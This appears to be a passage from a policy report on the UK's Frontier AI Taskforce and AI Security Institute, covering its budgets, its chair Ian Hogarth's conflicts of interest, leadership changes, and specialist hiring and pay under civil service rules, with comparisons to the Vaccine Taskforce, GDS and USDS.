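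DSIT (2025) divided the £240 million equally over four years. The resulting £60 million a year was 9 per cent less than the £66 million of the year before, and inflation would increase the cut in real terms, but DSIT described the money as enough "to maintain current operations". DSIT's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation over the same years, and ARIA's was due to more than double, from £184 million to £400 million. A flat budget was a rather odd choice for a body whose subject was changing so quickly.

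The break-up of DSIT in July 2026 put even this in some doubt. Computer Weekly reported that peers asked what would happen to science and technology funding during the reorganisation. Lionel Tarassenko said that such changes take 12 months, long enough for three generations of frontier models, and wanted reassurance that the Institute would not lose momentum.

In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the Institute an additional £120 million, equal to half its four-year settlement. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the chancellor, John Healey, included the money in his Budget. The Treasury gave no period for the £120 million, though it specified three years for its extra money for the AI Economics Institute, which studies AI's effects on jobs and growth. If the Institute received the £120 million evenly over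 the three years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

By then £100 million no longer looked like a large sum for this kind of work. The same Budget gave that much to a single AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and £40 million to a unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

All of these figures are plans. DSIT warned that its published allocations might not match its final spending, because it meant to move money between years and away from programmes that were not using it. Its accounts also combine many programmes under broad headings. According to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), it took a parliamentary question in February 2026 to establish which bodies one line of the 2024–25 accounts covered, among them the Met Office with £146 million. This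 makes it much easier to find out what ministers promised the Institute than what it spent, and the government's announcements don't show how quickly the first £100 million was spent.

This makes the best-known figure for the Institute hard to interpret. In May 2026 The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* put its government funding at £360 million, without a breakdown. The budgets from 2025–26 to 2029–30 total £306 million, or £406 million with the original £100 million, and neither matches. The £54 million gap between £306 million and £360 million may be the Institute's funding for 2024–25, but that is a guess. The original £100 million and the 2025–26 budget total only £166 million, so more than half of the £360 million must have been for years that had just begun or were still to come. The figure cannot include the £120 million, which ministers announced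 five months later.

The AI Security Institute also funds outside researchers, and puts these grants at more than £15 million. Its Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems act as their makers intend, has over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and a contribution from Microsoft, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Taking money from AI companies is slightly awkward for a body that Sunak created so that they would not be left to judge the safety of their own models. But OpenAI's share is small beside the Institute's budget, and it supports a research programme rather than the testing of OpenAI's models. The problem would be more serious if the Institute came to need such money to pay its testers.

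### How the other three units were funded

Manufacturers would not build production lines for unproven vaccines at their own expense, so the government, through the Vaccine Taskforce, paid them in advance. By December 2020 it had committed roughly £900 million that it could not recover if the vaccines failed.

A department that judged each of these contracts separately would have struggled to approve any, because each vaccine would probably fail. The case for the spending depended on buying several. If each candidate has a 10 per cent chance of working and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of seven works is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. At 5 per cent each, it is about 30 per cent. Candidates that all used the same method would have been more likely to fail together, so Kate Bingham's team chose vaccines of four different types. The odds also improved as trial results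 came in. Some of the money was still wasted, and in 2021 the government cancelled an order for 100 million doses from the French company Valneva. The loss was tolerable because every month of lockdown cost the economy billions.

The AI Taskforce had much less need to take risks with its money. It was mostly hiring people, and a unit can stop paying researchers who turn out to be the wrong hires, but a government cannot get back its deposit on a failed vaccine.

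GDS was funded more conventionally, through the Cabinet Office's budget. The 2015 Spending Review, which came after Francis Maude had left the Cabinet Office, gave it £450 million over four years. This let GDS plan ahead, but it had to persuade the Treasury that its work would save money. Departments also kept their own, much larger technology budgets. GDS could block some of their spending, but it could not simply pay for a better service and hand it over to them.

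USDS depended on Congress for funding. Its core money came from an Office of Management and Budget fund for overseeing government IT, which also paid for other work. Congress voted $30 million for that fund in 2016. In 2021 Congress gave USDS a further $200 million as part of pandemic relief, to use by September 2024. Agencies also reimbursed USDS for some of the engineers it sent them.

One advantage of reimbursement is that an agency that pays for help presumably wants it. But the two sides must negotiate an agreement before the engineers can start, and reimbursement favours agencies with money to spare over those in the most trouble. 18F, a similar team elsewhere in the US government, was supposed to recover all its costs from its customers but lost about $32 million in a little over two years.

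Charging AI companies would have suited the AI Taskforce even less. Medicines regulators charge the companies whose products they assess, but those companies cannot sell a drug without approval. An AI company that disliked the Institute's fees or findings could stop sending it models.

### What Parliament could check

Early money with few conditions is useful to a new unit. Hogarth was asking researchers to leave good jobs for a team that barely existed, and a budget already in place made it easier to believe that the team would still be there in a year. The loose conditions also let him start before he knew exactly what he needed. A normal business case would have required him to compare options and estimate benefits for a kind of testing that hardly anyone in government had done.

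Parliament lost most of its ability to judge whether the money was well spent. The Vaccine Taskforce's contracts specified doses and delivery dates, so anyone who saw them could tell whether a supplier had delivered. When Stowell asked Hogarth what the public would get for its £100 million, he said he would feel he had done a good job if the average British person felt safer and saw some tangible benefit in daily life. This was a decent ambition, but an auditor could hardly measure whether he had achieved it.

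The one promise in the April plan that Parliament could have checked was that the first public-service pilots would launch within six months. That deadline passed on 24 October 2023. Nine days later Sunak launched the Institute, whose remit no longer included public services.

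## A chair from the technology industry and a director from Downing Street

Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's unpaid chair, and Ollie Ilott, its director, could not easily have done each other's jobs. AI researchers and companies knew Hogarth, while Ilott was a career civil servant whom senior officials knew.

### What each of them brought

Hogarth had founded Songkick, a concert-listings company, and co-founded the investment fund Plural. He had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, and by 2023 he had invested in more than 50 AI companies, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023). He had also publicly criticised the industry, writing in the Financial Times in April 2023 that the race to build "God-like" AI could, at worst, destroy the human race. Ministers appointed him two months later. The UK government cited his commercial experience and his connections across the AI sector,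 but the essay probably helped at least as much with researchers who worried about the same risks.

Hogarth took the job on top of his existing one. He courted researchers and spoke for the unit to Parliament and the press. He was plainly new to Whitehall. When he gave Ilott's old title, Deputy Principal Private Secretary, in the Taskforce's first progress report, he added that he was still learning to speak "civil service".

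Ilott was a researcher at the Institute for Government before joining the civil service to work on Brexit, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. His COVID and Downing Street jobs followed. A prime minister's private office decides what reaches the prime minister and passes answers back to departments, so Ilott knew who could approve what and how to get a quick reply. At the Frontier AI Taskforce he led the civil servants who worked alongside the researchers.

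Hogarth praised Ilott's "General Groves" energy. Leslie Groves was the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project while the physicist Robert Oppenheimer directed its main laboratory. The comparison suits Ilott, but Hogarth was an investor and did not fill Oppenheimer's scientific role. That role went to Yarin Gal, an Oxford machine learning specialist, who became research director but kept his university post, leaving Ilott as the only one of the three without another job.

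The advisory board brought AI researchers together with the officials who knew the state's secrets about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Hogarth thought that Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, the director of GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser had never sat on a board together. Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security, had been a technology investor and so knew both groups. The board could only advise, and it was probably most useful for introducing people to each other. Having GCHQ's director on the board put the new unit in a much better position to get GCHQ's help.

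### Hogarth's shares

Hogarth's investments had taught him about the industry, but they gave him a conflict of interest. The Taskforce was going to test companies in which he owned shares, and its findings could change their value. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that he and Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, had gone through all his investments and worked out which companies the Taskforce's work would affect and what to do about each.

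The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) names four such companies: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold his shares in the first three. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI consultancy, although the department did not count it as a conflict. He still held shares in Stability AI, which makes image generators, but arranged to gain nothing from them personally.

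Shares in private companies can take months to sell, so DSIT fixed the price of Hogarth's shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so that he could not profit from the delay. He gave up a great deal of money. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. His stake would have grown less than 225-fold, because each new round of investment dilutes the earlier shareholders. He said that he had a mortgage and that the decision had not been trivial.

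The sales dealt with the clearest conflict, but Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural. He agreed to stay out of its decisions on companies within the Institute's scope, except for holdings where he was only a passive minority investor in a fund. He also agreed to stay out of government purchases from companies in which he had an interest, and to keep what he learned as chair from his outside businesses. The last promise is the hardest to check. An investor who learns early what new models can do knows something useful about many companies that the Institute will never test. Hogarth could have removed that advantage only by giving up investing, and he might well have refused the job on those terms.

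Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, suggested at the hearing in September 2023 that DSIT should publish the arrangements, partly for Hogarth's own protection. Hogarth welcomed the idea but thought there was a case for waiting until the sales were complete. Stowell wrote to the department ten days later. In a letter of 19 October, Munby declined to publish the statement that she and Hogarth had signed, because it was commercially sensitive. She offered a meeting and a summary that named no companies.

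Hogarth's argument justified delaying disclosure, but not refusing it. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) raised conflicts of interest again in its report the following February. DSIT published a register of his interests on 18 October 2024, a day short of a year after Munby's letter and under a different government. The register describes the main terms of the agreement but omits the size of his stakes and what he received for them.

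The delay mattered even at the original hearing, where Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, gave evidence beside Hogarth and told the peers that his company particularly welcomed Hogarth's appointment. Hogarth said he had invested in "some of these companies", but the peers had no published list showing that Stability AI was one. There is no sign that the investment influenced either man's evidence, but the peers should have been able to judge that for themselves.

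### Appointment without open competition

Hogarth was a direct ministerial appointee, meaning a minister chose him for an office that no law had created. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Registers of interest in DSIT* (2024) describes such roles as usually short-term and advisory, typically leading a government review, for example. Ministers don't have to advertise them, and the announcement of Hogarth's appointment mentioned no competition. Ministers may therefore pick someone they already know and never find out whether there was a better candidate.

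The best defence is that the government was in a hurry. When Sovereign AI, another government unit, chose a managing partner in 2026, it considered more than 60 candidates in five stages over three months, according to its *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026). If DSIT had started a similar process in mid-June 2023, the Taskforce would have had no chair until mid-September, about seven weeks before the summit.

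This is a better excuse for the first appointment than for the later ones. Hogarth's first term lasted 18 months, which was plenty of time to advertise the job. DSIT instead gave him a two-month term in December 2024 and a ten-month term in February 2025. He was still chair in May 2026, almost three years after he was first appointed, although appointments of this kind are supposed to be short.

The High Court had considered similar appointments, made during the pandemic, in February 2022. The Good Law Project, a campaign group, and the Runnymede Trust, a race equality charity, had challenged the government's habit of filling senior posts without competition. The court found that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, had breached the public sector equality duty when he decided how to fill two posts in 2020. The duty requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect equality between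 different groups. Dido Harding, the Baroness Harding who later questioned Hogarth, had become interim chair of the National Institute for Health Protection, and Mike Coupe, a former chief executive of Sainsbury's, had become director of testing at NHS Test and Trace.

The finding did not cover Kate Bingham's appointment to the Vaccine Taskforce. The court also rejected the claims of bias and indirect discrimination, and it did not rule that ministers must always hold a competition. A minister can still appoint somebody like Hogarth directly, but must consider equality first and be able to show that they did.

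### Closeness to the companies

The Institute would have depended on the companies' cooperation even if its chair had never owned shares in them. In the summer of 2023 the government asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to copy it. The companies refused. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that officials then realised they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface, privately admitted that asking had been a mistake, and concluded that it was far more important to keep the companies friendly. Geoffrey Irving, then the Institute's chief scientist, told TIME that such a relationship was hard to avoid while access was voluntary.

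Hogarth was willing to criticise the industry. He told the peers that companies with closed models were opaque about their training data and could use their lead to raise the money they needed to stay ahead. He had sued Ticketmaster for anti-competitive behaviour and said it had left him with "real scar tissue around monopolies". But he was also wary of open models, because nobody can recall one after its release.

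People can also move from government to the companies, and divestment on arrival does not address this. Matt Clifford was vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023 and chair of ARIA, the research funding agency. The science minister told MPs that officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic (McDonald, 2026). They decided in August that he could do both jobs if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company. Anthropic's plans became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the two roles a "clear conflict of interest", and on 6 September Clifford resigned from ARIA.

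He stayed until 6 November to allow a handover. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to its department every fortnight. McDonald set out these conditions in his letter to MPs, so Parliament learned within weeks the kind of detail it had waited a year for in Hogarth's case. The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) also asked whether ministers would review the rules on moving between senior public roles and technology companies. McDonald said only that officials would look at ways to strengthen his own department's handling of conflicts of interest.

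Clifford's resignation concerned ARIA, not the Institute, and his place on the advisory board gave him no power over test results. But the worry applies to any organisation that tests these companies, because someone who hopes to work for a company has a reason to please it, even if they own no shares in it.

### The expertise that the Taskforce left out

Harding complained that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and her argument was stronger than Hogarth's reply. When he cited the IVF rules, she pointed out that Mary Warnock, who led the inquiry behind them, was a philosopher, not a biologist. Hogarth's best counterexample was board member Helen Stokes-Lampard, a GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. She could hardly represent all of civil society, though she could tell the board what happens when patients diagnose themselves with ChatGPT.

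The Taskforce's partners were somewhat more varied than its board. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for new ways to govern technology, joined on secondment to help design tests of AI's effects on society. Hogarth promised more board members, but the AI Security Institute later described the board as made up of "national security and machine learning leaders", so the board's balance had probably not changed much.

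Hogarth said he had found one frontier AI researcher at DSIT, with three years' experience, and had raised the total experience to more than 50 years in 11 weeks. Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor, objected to the claim that government had lacked expertise. He said it annoyed him a little, since he had worked with government for seven years. He had served on its AI Council, and public money was already supporting AI research at the Alan Turing Institute and in two £30 million programmes on trustworthy and responsible AI.

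Both men had a point, because they were counting different people. Hogarth counted only specialists in the newest models whom the department itself employed. This was rather unfair to the eminent professors who advised ministers, but advisers with university jobs could not spend months testing a model before its release. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, who might have been expected to side with Lawrence, agreed with Hogarth that most of the leading work was happening in company laboratories and that government had to change its approach.

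Lawrence had warned that a central group struggles to spread its knowledge. He preferred Amazon's method, which put machine learning specialists in the teams with a problem to solve. He had tried to interest the Taskforce in projects like this, such as working with the call centres that handle the public's dealings with government.

The Institute has been fairly good at passing its knowledge upwards. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalled helping, in his first few days, to get the technical details right in the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. He said that he had plenty of access to senior decision-makers and that technical research had shaped policy in many cases. He liked the job and was encouraging others to apply, so he was not neutral, but a colleague's career supports his account. In August 2025 Jade Leung, the Institute's chief technology officer,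 also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser and began to split her time between the two roles, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI Adviser* (2025). This influence does not help a call centre, and Lawrence was right about that part of government, which the Institute was no longer instructed to help.

### Bingham, Bracken and Dickerson

The other three units also had leaders from outside government, but on different terms.

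| Leader | Previous work | Status | Pay | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce and the Institute | Technology investor | Part-time chair, direct ministerial appointee | None | From June 2023 |
| Kate Bingham, Vaccine Taskforce | Biotechnology investor | Chair, appointed directly by the prime minister | None | May to December 2020 |
| Mike Bracken, GDS | Head of digital development at the Guardian | Civil servant | Salary | July 2011 to September 2015 |
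| Mikey Dickerson, USDS | Engineering manager at Google | Federal employee | Salary | August 2014 to January 2017 |

Hogarth's position was closest to Bingham's. Both were investors who took unpaid posts chairing government taskforces that dealt with the industry they invested in, and both worked with an experienced official. Bingham worked with Nick Elliott, the Vaccine Taskforce's director general, who came from defence procurement. Her conflicts of interest were at least as awkward as Hogarth's. Her firm invested in companies that developed medicines, and her husband, Jesse Norman, was a Treasury minister while the Treasury was approving the taskforce's funding. But she had a defined task and left after about seven months, whereas Hogarth's appointment has outlasted two prime ministers.

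Bracken and Dickerson ran their units themselves, full time. They had to manage staff and argue with departments every day, which a part-time chair could not have done. Neither made his living by investing in the companies his unit dealt with. Dickerson would have faced stricter rules if he had, because American law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on matters that affect their own finances unless they have an exemption. American law also generally stops agencies from accepting free labour, so the engineers who came to rescue HealthCare.gov had to go on a contractor's payroll.

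An unpaid chair lets a government borrow somebody who would never take a civil service job. The drawback is that few people can afford to work for nothing, and those who can are likely to have investments.

### The leaders of the Institute since 2023

Hogarth has provided most of the continuity at the top, as the Institute has had three directors.

| Post | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | From June 2023; still in post in May 2026 |
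| Director | Ollie Ilott | 2023 to September 2025 |
| Interim director | Adam Beaumont | September 2025 to August 2026 |
| Director | Henry de Zoete | From August 2026 |

Ilott left when he was promoted in August 2025 to interim director general for AI at DSIT, where his responsibilities included the Institute he had helped to found. Beaumont had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said that his arrival cemented the focus on national security, and Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw it as a further step away from safety. Both readings were reasonable, though the Taskforce had put GCHQ's director on its board two years earlier. UKTN reported that Beaumont returned to GCHQ when de Zoete took over.

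The original pairing of chair and director has also changed. The Civil Service's *Director AISI*, an advertisement for the director's job, describes the director and a chief research officer as equal co-leaders of about 200 staff. The director handles policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer decides the scientific direction. In 2023 the Taskforce had relied on a part-time chair and a professor on loan from Oxford for much of the technical leadership that the chief research officer now provides.

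Like Hogarth, de Zoete has founded a technology company, and like Ilott, he knows Whitehall well, though as a political adviser rather than a career official. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, reports that he worked for Michael Gove, a Conservative education secretary, and then ran Vote Leave's digital campaign for Brexit. He returned to government in March 2026, under Labour, as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. A minister can choose who fills Hogarth's post, but de Zoete's is in the civil service, which has much stricter recruitment rules.

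## Hiring specialists under civil service rules

Most of the researchers Ian Hogarth wanted would be civil servants, so ministers could not pick them as they had picked him. In 2023 the Taskforce relied on professors on loan and outside organisations. From 2024 a special arrangement with the civil service regulator allowed the Institute to hire well-paid specialists without asking permission for each one.

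### From first contact to contract

The AI Safety Institute's spring 2026 job advertisement for a head of operations, *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, described a team that seeks out people at AI companies and startups who would not normally consider working in government.

AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an advert from August 2026, lists the next steps. Applicants send a CV and a short note, then have a brief screening interview. They then do a take-home exercise and discuss it with somebody who already does the job. The process ends with a behavioural interview and half an hour with the Institute's leaders. Civil service panels usually expect candidates to describe their past work in a set format, but AI Security Institute's *Careers* tells applicants that they need not do so.

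The Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but its policy and operations staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Security vetting is a bigger obstacle for foreigners. Clearance for secret material usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain, though the August advert required five. The highest clearance usually requires ten. Not every job needs vetting, but an engineer who has just moved to Britain may have to wait years to do the most sensitive work.

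The Institute offers each successful applicant a contract, often for two years, at one of five pay levels. Whether the contract is lawful depends on how the Institute chose the person.

### The competition rule and its exceptions

Section 10 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* sets out the rule of fair and open competition for civil service appointments. Old Square Chambers, a set of barristers, reported a 2017 case about teachers whom the prison service had taken on as sessional workers without a competition. The appeal tribunal held that the service had no power to appoint them that way and treated their contracts as void. A department that hired an engineer without one could also leave that engineer with no valid contract.

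Section 12 of the same Act allows the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, to make exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. The Commission recognises ten kinds of exception, and most requests are for temporary appointments or for secondments, in which another employer lends the government a member of staff. Departments can approve most exceptions themselves for up to two years.

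Departments need the Civil Service Commission's approval in advance to appoint anyone by exception at director level, or in a lower grade if the salary reaches the bottom of the directors' pay band, roughly £100,000, according to the Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024). This was awkward for the Institute, where an engineer might manage nobody but would earn enough to need the same approval as a director.

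### The improvised team of 2023

The Taskforce had no time to design a new recruitment system before the November summit, so it used existing arrangements. It borrowed academics such as Yarin Gal, its research director, and David Krueger, a Cambridge machine learning specialist who helped plan the research programme. Others came on secondment. Researchers who wanted to join could fill in an online form or answer a LinkedIn advert.

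The Taskforce also relied on partner organisations, and had 11 by the end of October, according to its *Second progress report* (2023). Apollo Research, for example, worked on the risk that people might lose control of an AI system. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex, led the work at Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm. The partners' staff did not become civil servants, so the competition rule did not apply to them. But much of what they learned stayed with their employers, whereas Hogarth's main aim was to build expertise inside government.

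By the spring of 2024 the AI Safety Institute was using exceptions more openly. It advertised four jobs lasting 12 to 24 months and labelled them "Temporary (not fair and open)". People could see the jobs and apply, but the Institute was not promising a competition that met all the Commission's rules.

### Class approvals

In 2024 the Institute told the Commission that the people it wanted to hire were used to starting a job about a week after applying. Many AI companies probably take longer, but a department that needed the regulator's consent for each engineer would have struggled to compete even with them.

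The two bodies agreed to try what the Commission calls class approvals. A class approval gives a department a fixed number of exceptions before it has chosen the people. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the pilot. DSIT first had to make a business case, in which it argued that the Institute had an urgent task and needed skills it could not find elsewhere in government. The Commission then limited the types of role and required both technical and behavioural interviews. The Institute had to report regularly on whom it hired. The pilot began with a small number of appointments, and the Commission raised the limit as it became more confident in the process.

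The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people the Institute appointed this way, all for 24 months. They include software engineers, the head of alignment and the chief information security officer. The true number may be higher, because the Commission leaves out anyone whose name it must keep confidential.

All 15 were hired under the exception for temporary appointments, which is meant for urgent or short-term work and does not require any special skill. The exception for "highly specialist skills" sounds like a better fit, but departments asked for it only five times in 2024–25. One attraction of a temporary appointment is that the department can later make the person permanent, if the Commission approves how the department assesses them.

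The Commission has since offered class approvals to other organisations. It issued ten in 2024–25 (Civil Service Commission, 2025). One allowed the Ministry of Defence to bring in Australians for up to five years to learn about nuclear submarines, and another covered digital specialists on secondment to the Cabinet Office. Later approvals included ones for academics at the Foreign Office and lawyers at the competition regulator. These schemes mostly borrow people from other employers, so they are less ambitious than the Institute's, which puts its recruits on the government payroll at unusual salaries.

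### An ordinary salary plus an allowance

The Institute pays its specialists an ordinary civil service salary and adds a "technical allowance", which can be larger than the salary itself. In 2025 the top rate in AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer* was £68,770 plus an allowance of £76,230, making £145,000. The allowance is ordinary taxable pay, and staff can spend it as they like. By August 2026 the rates were:

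| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

This design lets the Institute pay more without changing the salary scale for everyone else. It also saves money on pensions, because the employer's contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base salary. For somebody at level 7 in 2026, the contribution is about £21,600 a year. It would be about £42,000 if it applied to the full £145,000.

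The total at each level did not change between the two adverts. At level 7 the base rose by £5,835 and the allowance fell by the same amount. A new recruit in 2026 therefore got a slightly better pension than one in 2025 but no extra pay, despite a year of inflation.

The ceiling probably has more to do with Treasury rules than with the market for engineers. A Treasury minister must approve central government pay, including allowances, above a set threshold. The threshold was £150,000 for several years, and £145,000 was just below it. HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) puts it at £174,000, which in principle lets the Institute raise pay somewhat. The rules are looser for secondees, because only the part of their salary that the government reimburses to their employer counts, such as £100,000 of a £250,000 salary.

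### How many researchers £100 million would buy

When Hogarth told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he was spending mainly on researchers, Baroness Harding replied that "£100 million does buy you quite a lot of them". She was right. At the top rate of 2025, one researcher cost £164,900 a year, made up of £145,000 in pay and about £19,900 in employer pension contributions. At that rate, £100 million would pay for about 606 researcher-years, or roughly 300 people for two years. If everyone earned £90,000, in the middle of level 4, it would pay for about 980 researcher-years.

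The calculation leaves out employer national insurance, which would add £21,000 a year at the top rate and bring the 606 down to about 540. It also leaves out the officials, offices, security, outside contracts and computing that the Taskforce had to pay for. Even so, Hogarth's ten specialists of September 2023 would have cost only about £1.6 million a year at the top rate. The size of the team at that point was limited by the difficulty of persuading people to accept what the government could offer each of them, and clearly not by money.

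### Competing with the AI companies

Hogarth told the peers that companies were offering his candidates ten times as much to stay in the private sector. The Institute's first jobs, advertised in November 2023, paid £85,000 to £135,000. The Stack noted that this was well above the average of about £39,000 for a civil servant in London, but it also cited a 2018 report that OpenAI was paying researchers more than $1 million. By May 2026, according to The New York Times, many of the Institute's staff had given up packages worth millions of dollars.

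The Taskforce admitted that it could not compete on pay but said it could compete on "mission". This was partly a recruiting slogan, but some well-qualified people did take the jobs. Geoffrey Irving, for example, had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he thought coordination was important and that too few people were working on it.

The Institute can also offer responsibility early in a career. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, was 25 in May 2026 and had chosen the Institute over a technology job in San Francisco. His team attacks models from several rival companies, often before release, which no single company could offer him. This offer probably works best for people in their twenties and those who have already made their money. A 35-year-old researcher with children and a London mortgage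 gives up more by joining.

### Growth, experience and turnover

| Date | Technical team |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 researcher |
| September 2023 | 10 researchers |
| February 2024 | 23 researchers |
| May 2024 | More than 30 researchers |
| 2026 | More than 100 technical staff |

Hogarth had hoped for faster growth. In February 2024 he announced that he aimed to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year (Hogarth, *Third progress report*, 2024). The figure of more than 30 comes from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The last row of the table is not quite comparable with the others, because "technical staff" is broader than "researchers" and may include engineers and programme managers. The Institute had around 250 staff in total in spring 2026, so more than half may have been in policy, operations and other work. The New York Times gave the total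 as roughly 100 that May, but probably counted only technical staff.

In 2023 the Taskforce preferred to measure its progress in years of collective experience. Hogarth reported about 50 years in September, and the total reached 150 by the end of October. He deserves some credit for choosing a measure, publishing the starting point and reporting against it, which few government units do in their first months.

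Total years of experience was not a very good measure, however. It depends mostly on the number of people, and ten people with one year each score the same as one person with ten. A professor who comes in one day a week could add as much as a full-time engineer. The ten specialists in September averaged about five years each, which would take them back to 2018, two years before OpenAI released GPT-3, so some of the "frontier" experience must have been with much smaller models or in machine learning generally. The number of full-time researchers, and how long they stayed, would have been more useful. By May 2024 Hogarth was reporting the number of researchers instead.

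The Institute does not appear to publish how many people leave. Its careers page describes both Irving and Gal as former leaders, but two prominent departures don't show how many other staff have left. In mid-2026 it advertised for an *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* to work on pay and retention, which suggests that keeping staff was at least a concern. Two-year contracts make retention a constant concern. If all 100 technical staff were on them, the Institute would have to renew or replace about 50 people every year to stay the same size.

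### How USDS and GDS hired

USDS also hired engineers for short terms through the "excepted service", a category in American law for federal jobs that do not go through the usual competitive process. Terms lasted up to two years, and USDS could extend them to four. Engineers interviewed the candidates, as at the Institute. There was no technical allowance, so recruits were paid on the ordinary federal scale, which stopped at about $192,000 in 2024. This was more than the Institute's maximum but far less than a senior engineer could earn at Google.

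The time limit kept bringing in people who knew current technology, and it made the job easier to accept, because an engineer could treat it as a break from a private career. But replacing an agency's old computer system can easily take longer than two years, and the people who understood the project best might leave before it was finished.

USDS later also tried to improve the normal hiring process. Federal personnel staff often screened applicants with questionnaires in which people rated their own skills, which gave those who overrated themselves an advantage over those who answered honestly. From 2019 USDS and the government's personnel office tested a system in which specialists in the job reviewed the applications and conducted the interviews. Several agencies could then hire from the same list of successful candidates. This reform was arguably more valuable than the exception USDS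 used for its own staff, because agencies without a famous digital unit could use it.

GDS relied heavily on contractors in its early years. Contractors are not civil servants, so GDS could bring them in without a civil service competition and pay them market rates. At £700 a day, a contractor working 220 days a year costs £154,000, more than the Institute's best-paid engineer. Contractors also take their knowledge with them when they leave. The practice remains common in government. In March 2025 DSIT, which by then housed GDS, approved a £54 million arrangement for temporary workers, according to the DSIT (2025) list of exceptions to spending controls. GDS's share of that is unknown.

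The government also developed a special pay framework for digital and data specialists, which lets departments add allowances for scarce skills. The Institute says in its adverts that its technical jobs fall outside this framework because they need deep expertise in frontier AI. Those jobs have a separate, more generous pay arrangement.

### Fairness, networks and unequal pay

Informal hiring is risky in an unusually small and well-connected field. In October 2023 the Taskforce thanked AI researchers who had been telling people in their networks to join. Referrals were a sensible way to find rare skills quickly, but people tend to recommend those they know and agree with. A capable candidate who had never worked at a leading company, or who doubted the Taskforce's view of the risks, was less likely to hear about the job. The technical tests reduce the risk of hiring someone incompetent, but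 they do not correct this bias in who applies.

Appointments by exception became politically controversial in the summer of 2024, when the new Labour government brought people with party links into the civil service. The controversy included DSIT's appointment of Emily Middleton, who had worked with Labour in opposition, as a director general. DSIT's freedom of information response, *Appointments by exception between 19 August and 4 July 2024* (2024), lists her alongside five technical staff at the Institute, although nothing suggests that the technical staff's appointments were political.

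The Commission responded by reviewing the exceptions that departments had approved themselves that July and August. It counted 550, about half the usual number for two months, and was largely satisfied with how departments handled them. But some departments had asked for the full two years without explaining why they could not hold a competition sooner, or had given little reason for choosing a particular person. The Commission told departments to record how they found each appointee, check for conflicts of interest and plan for a successor. It also began publishing its own senior approvals monthly instead of yearly.

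This is only modest reassurance about the Institute, because the review relied on what departments reported and did not cover appointments that needed the Commission's own approval, which include those of the Institute's best-paid specialists. Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, said of class approvals that it had applied its principles with judgement and had not lowered standards. The conditions it imposed support her claim, but the Commission helped to design the scheme, so someone else should judge whether it has worked.

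The Institute's technical specialists can earn much more than its other staff. The deputy director it sought in 2026 to run recruitment, finance and security would start on £81,000, less than a level 4 engineer. The pay and reward lead would earn £44,620, well below the £70,395 allowance that a level 7 specialist receives on top of salary. The gap exists because the Institute hires from two very different labour markets, and paying engineers less would not help the other staff. It is harder to defend where technical and non-technical roles overlap. The August advert offered the technical allowance to programme managers without requiring them to be machine learning researchers. A policy official who works beside them every day and also has to understand the models might reasonably ask why policy staff do not receive it.

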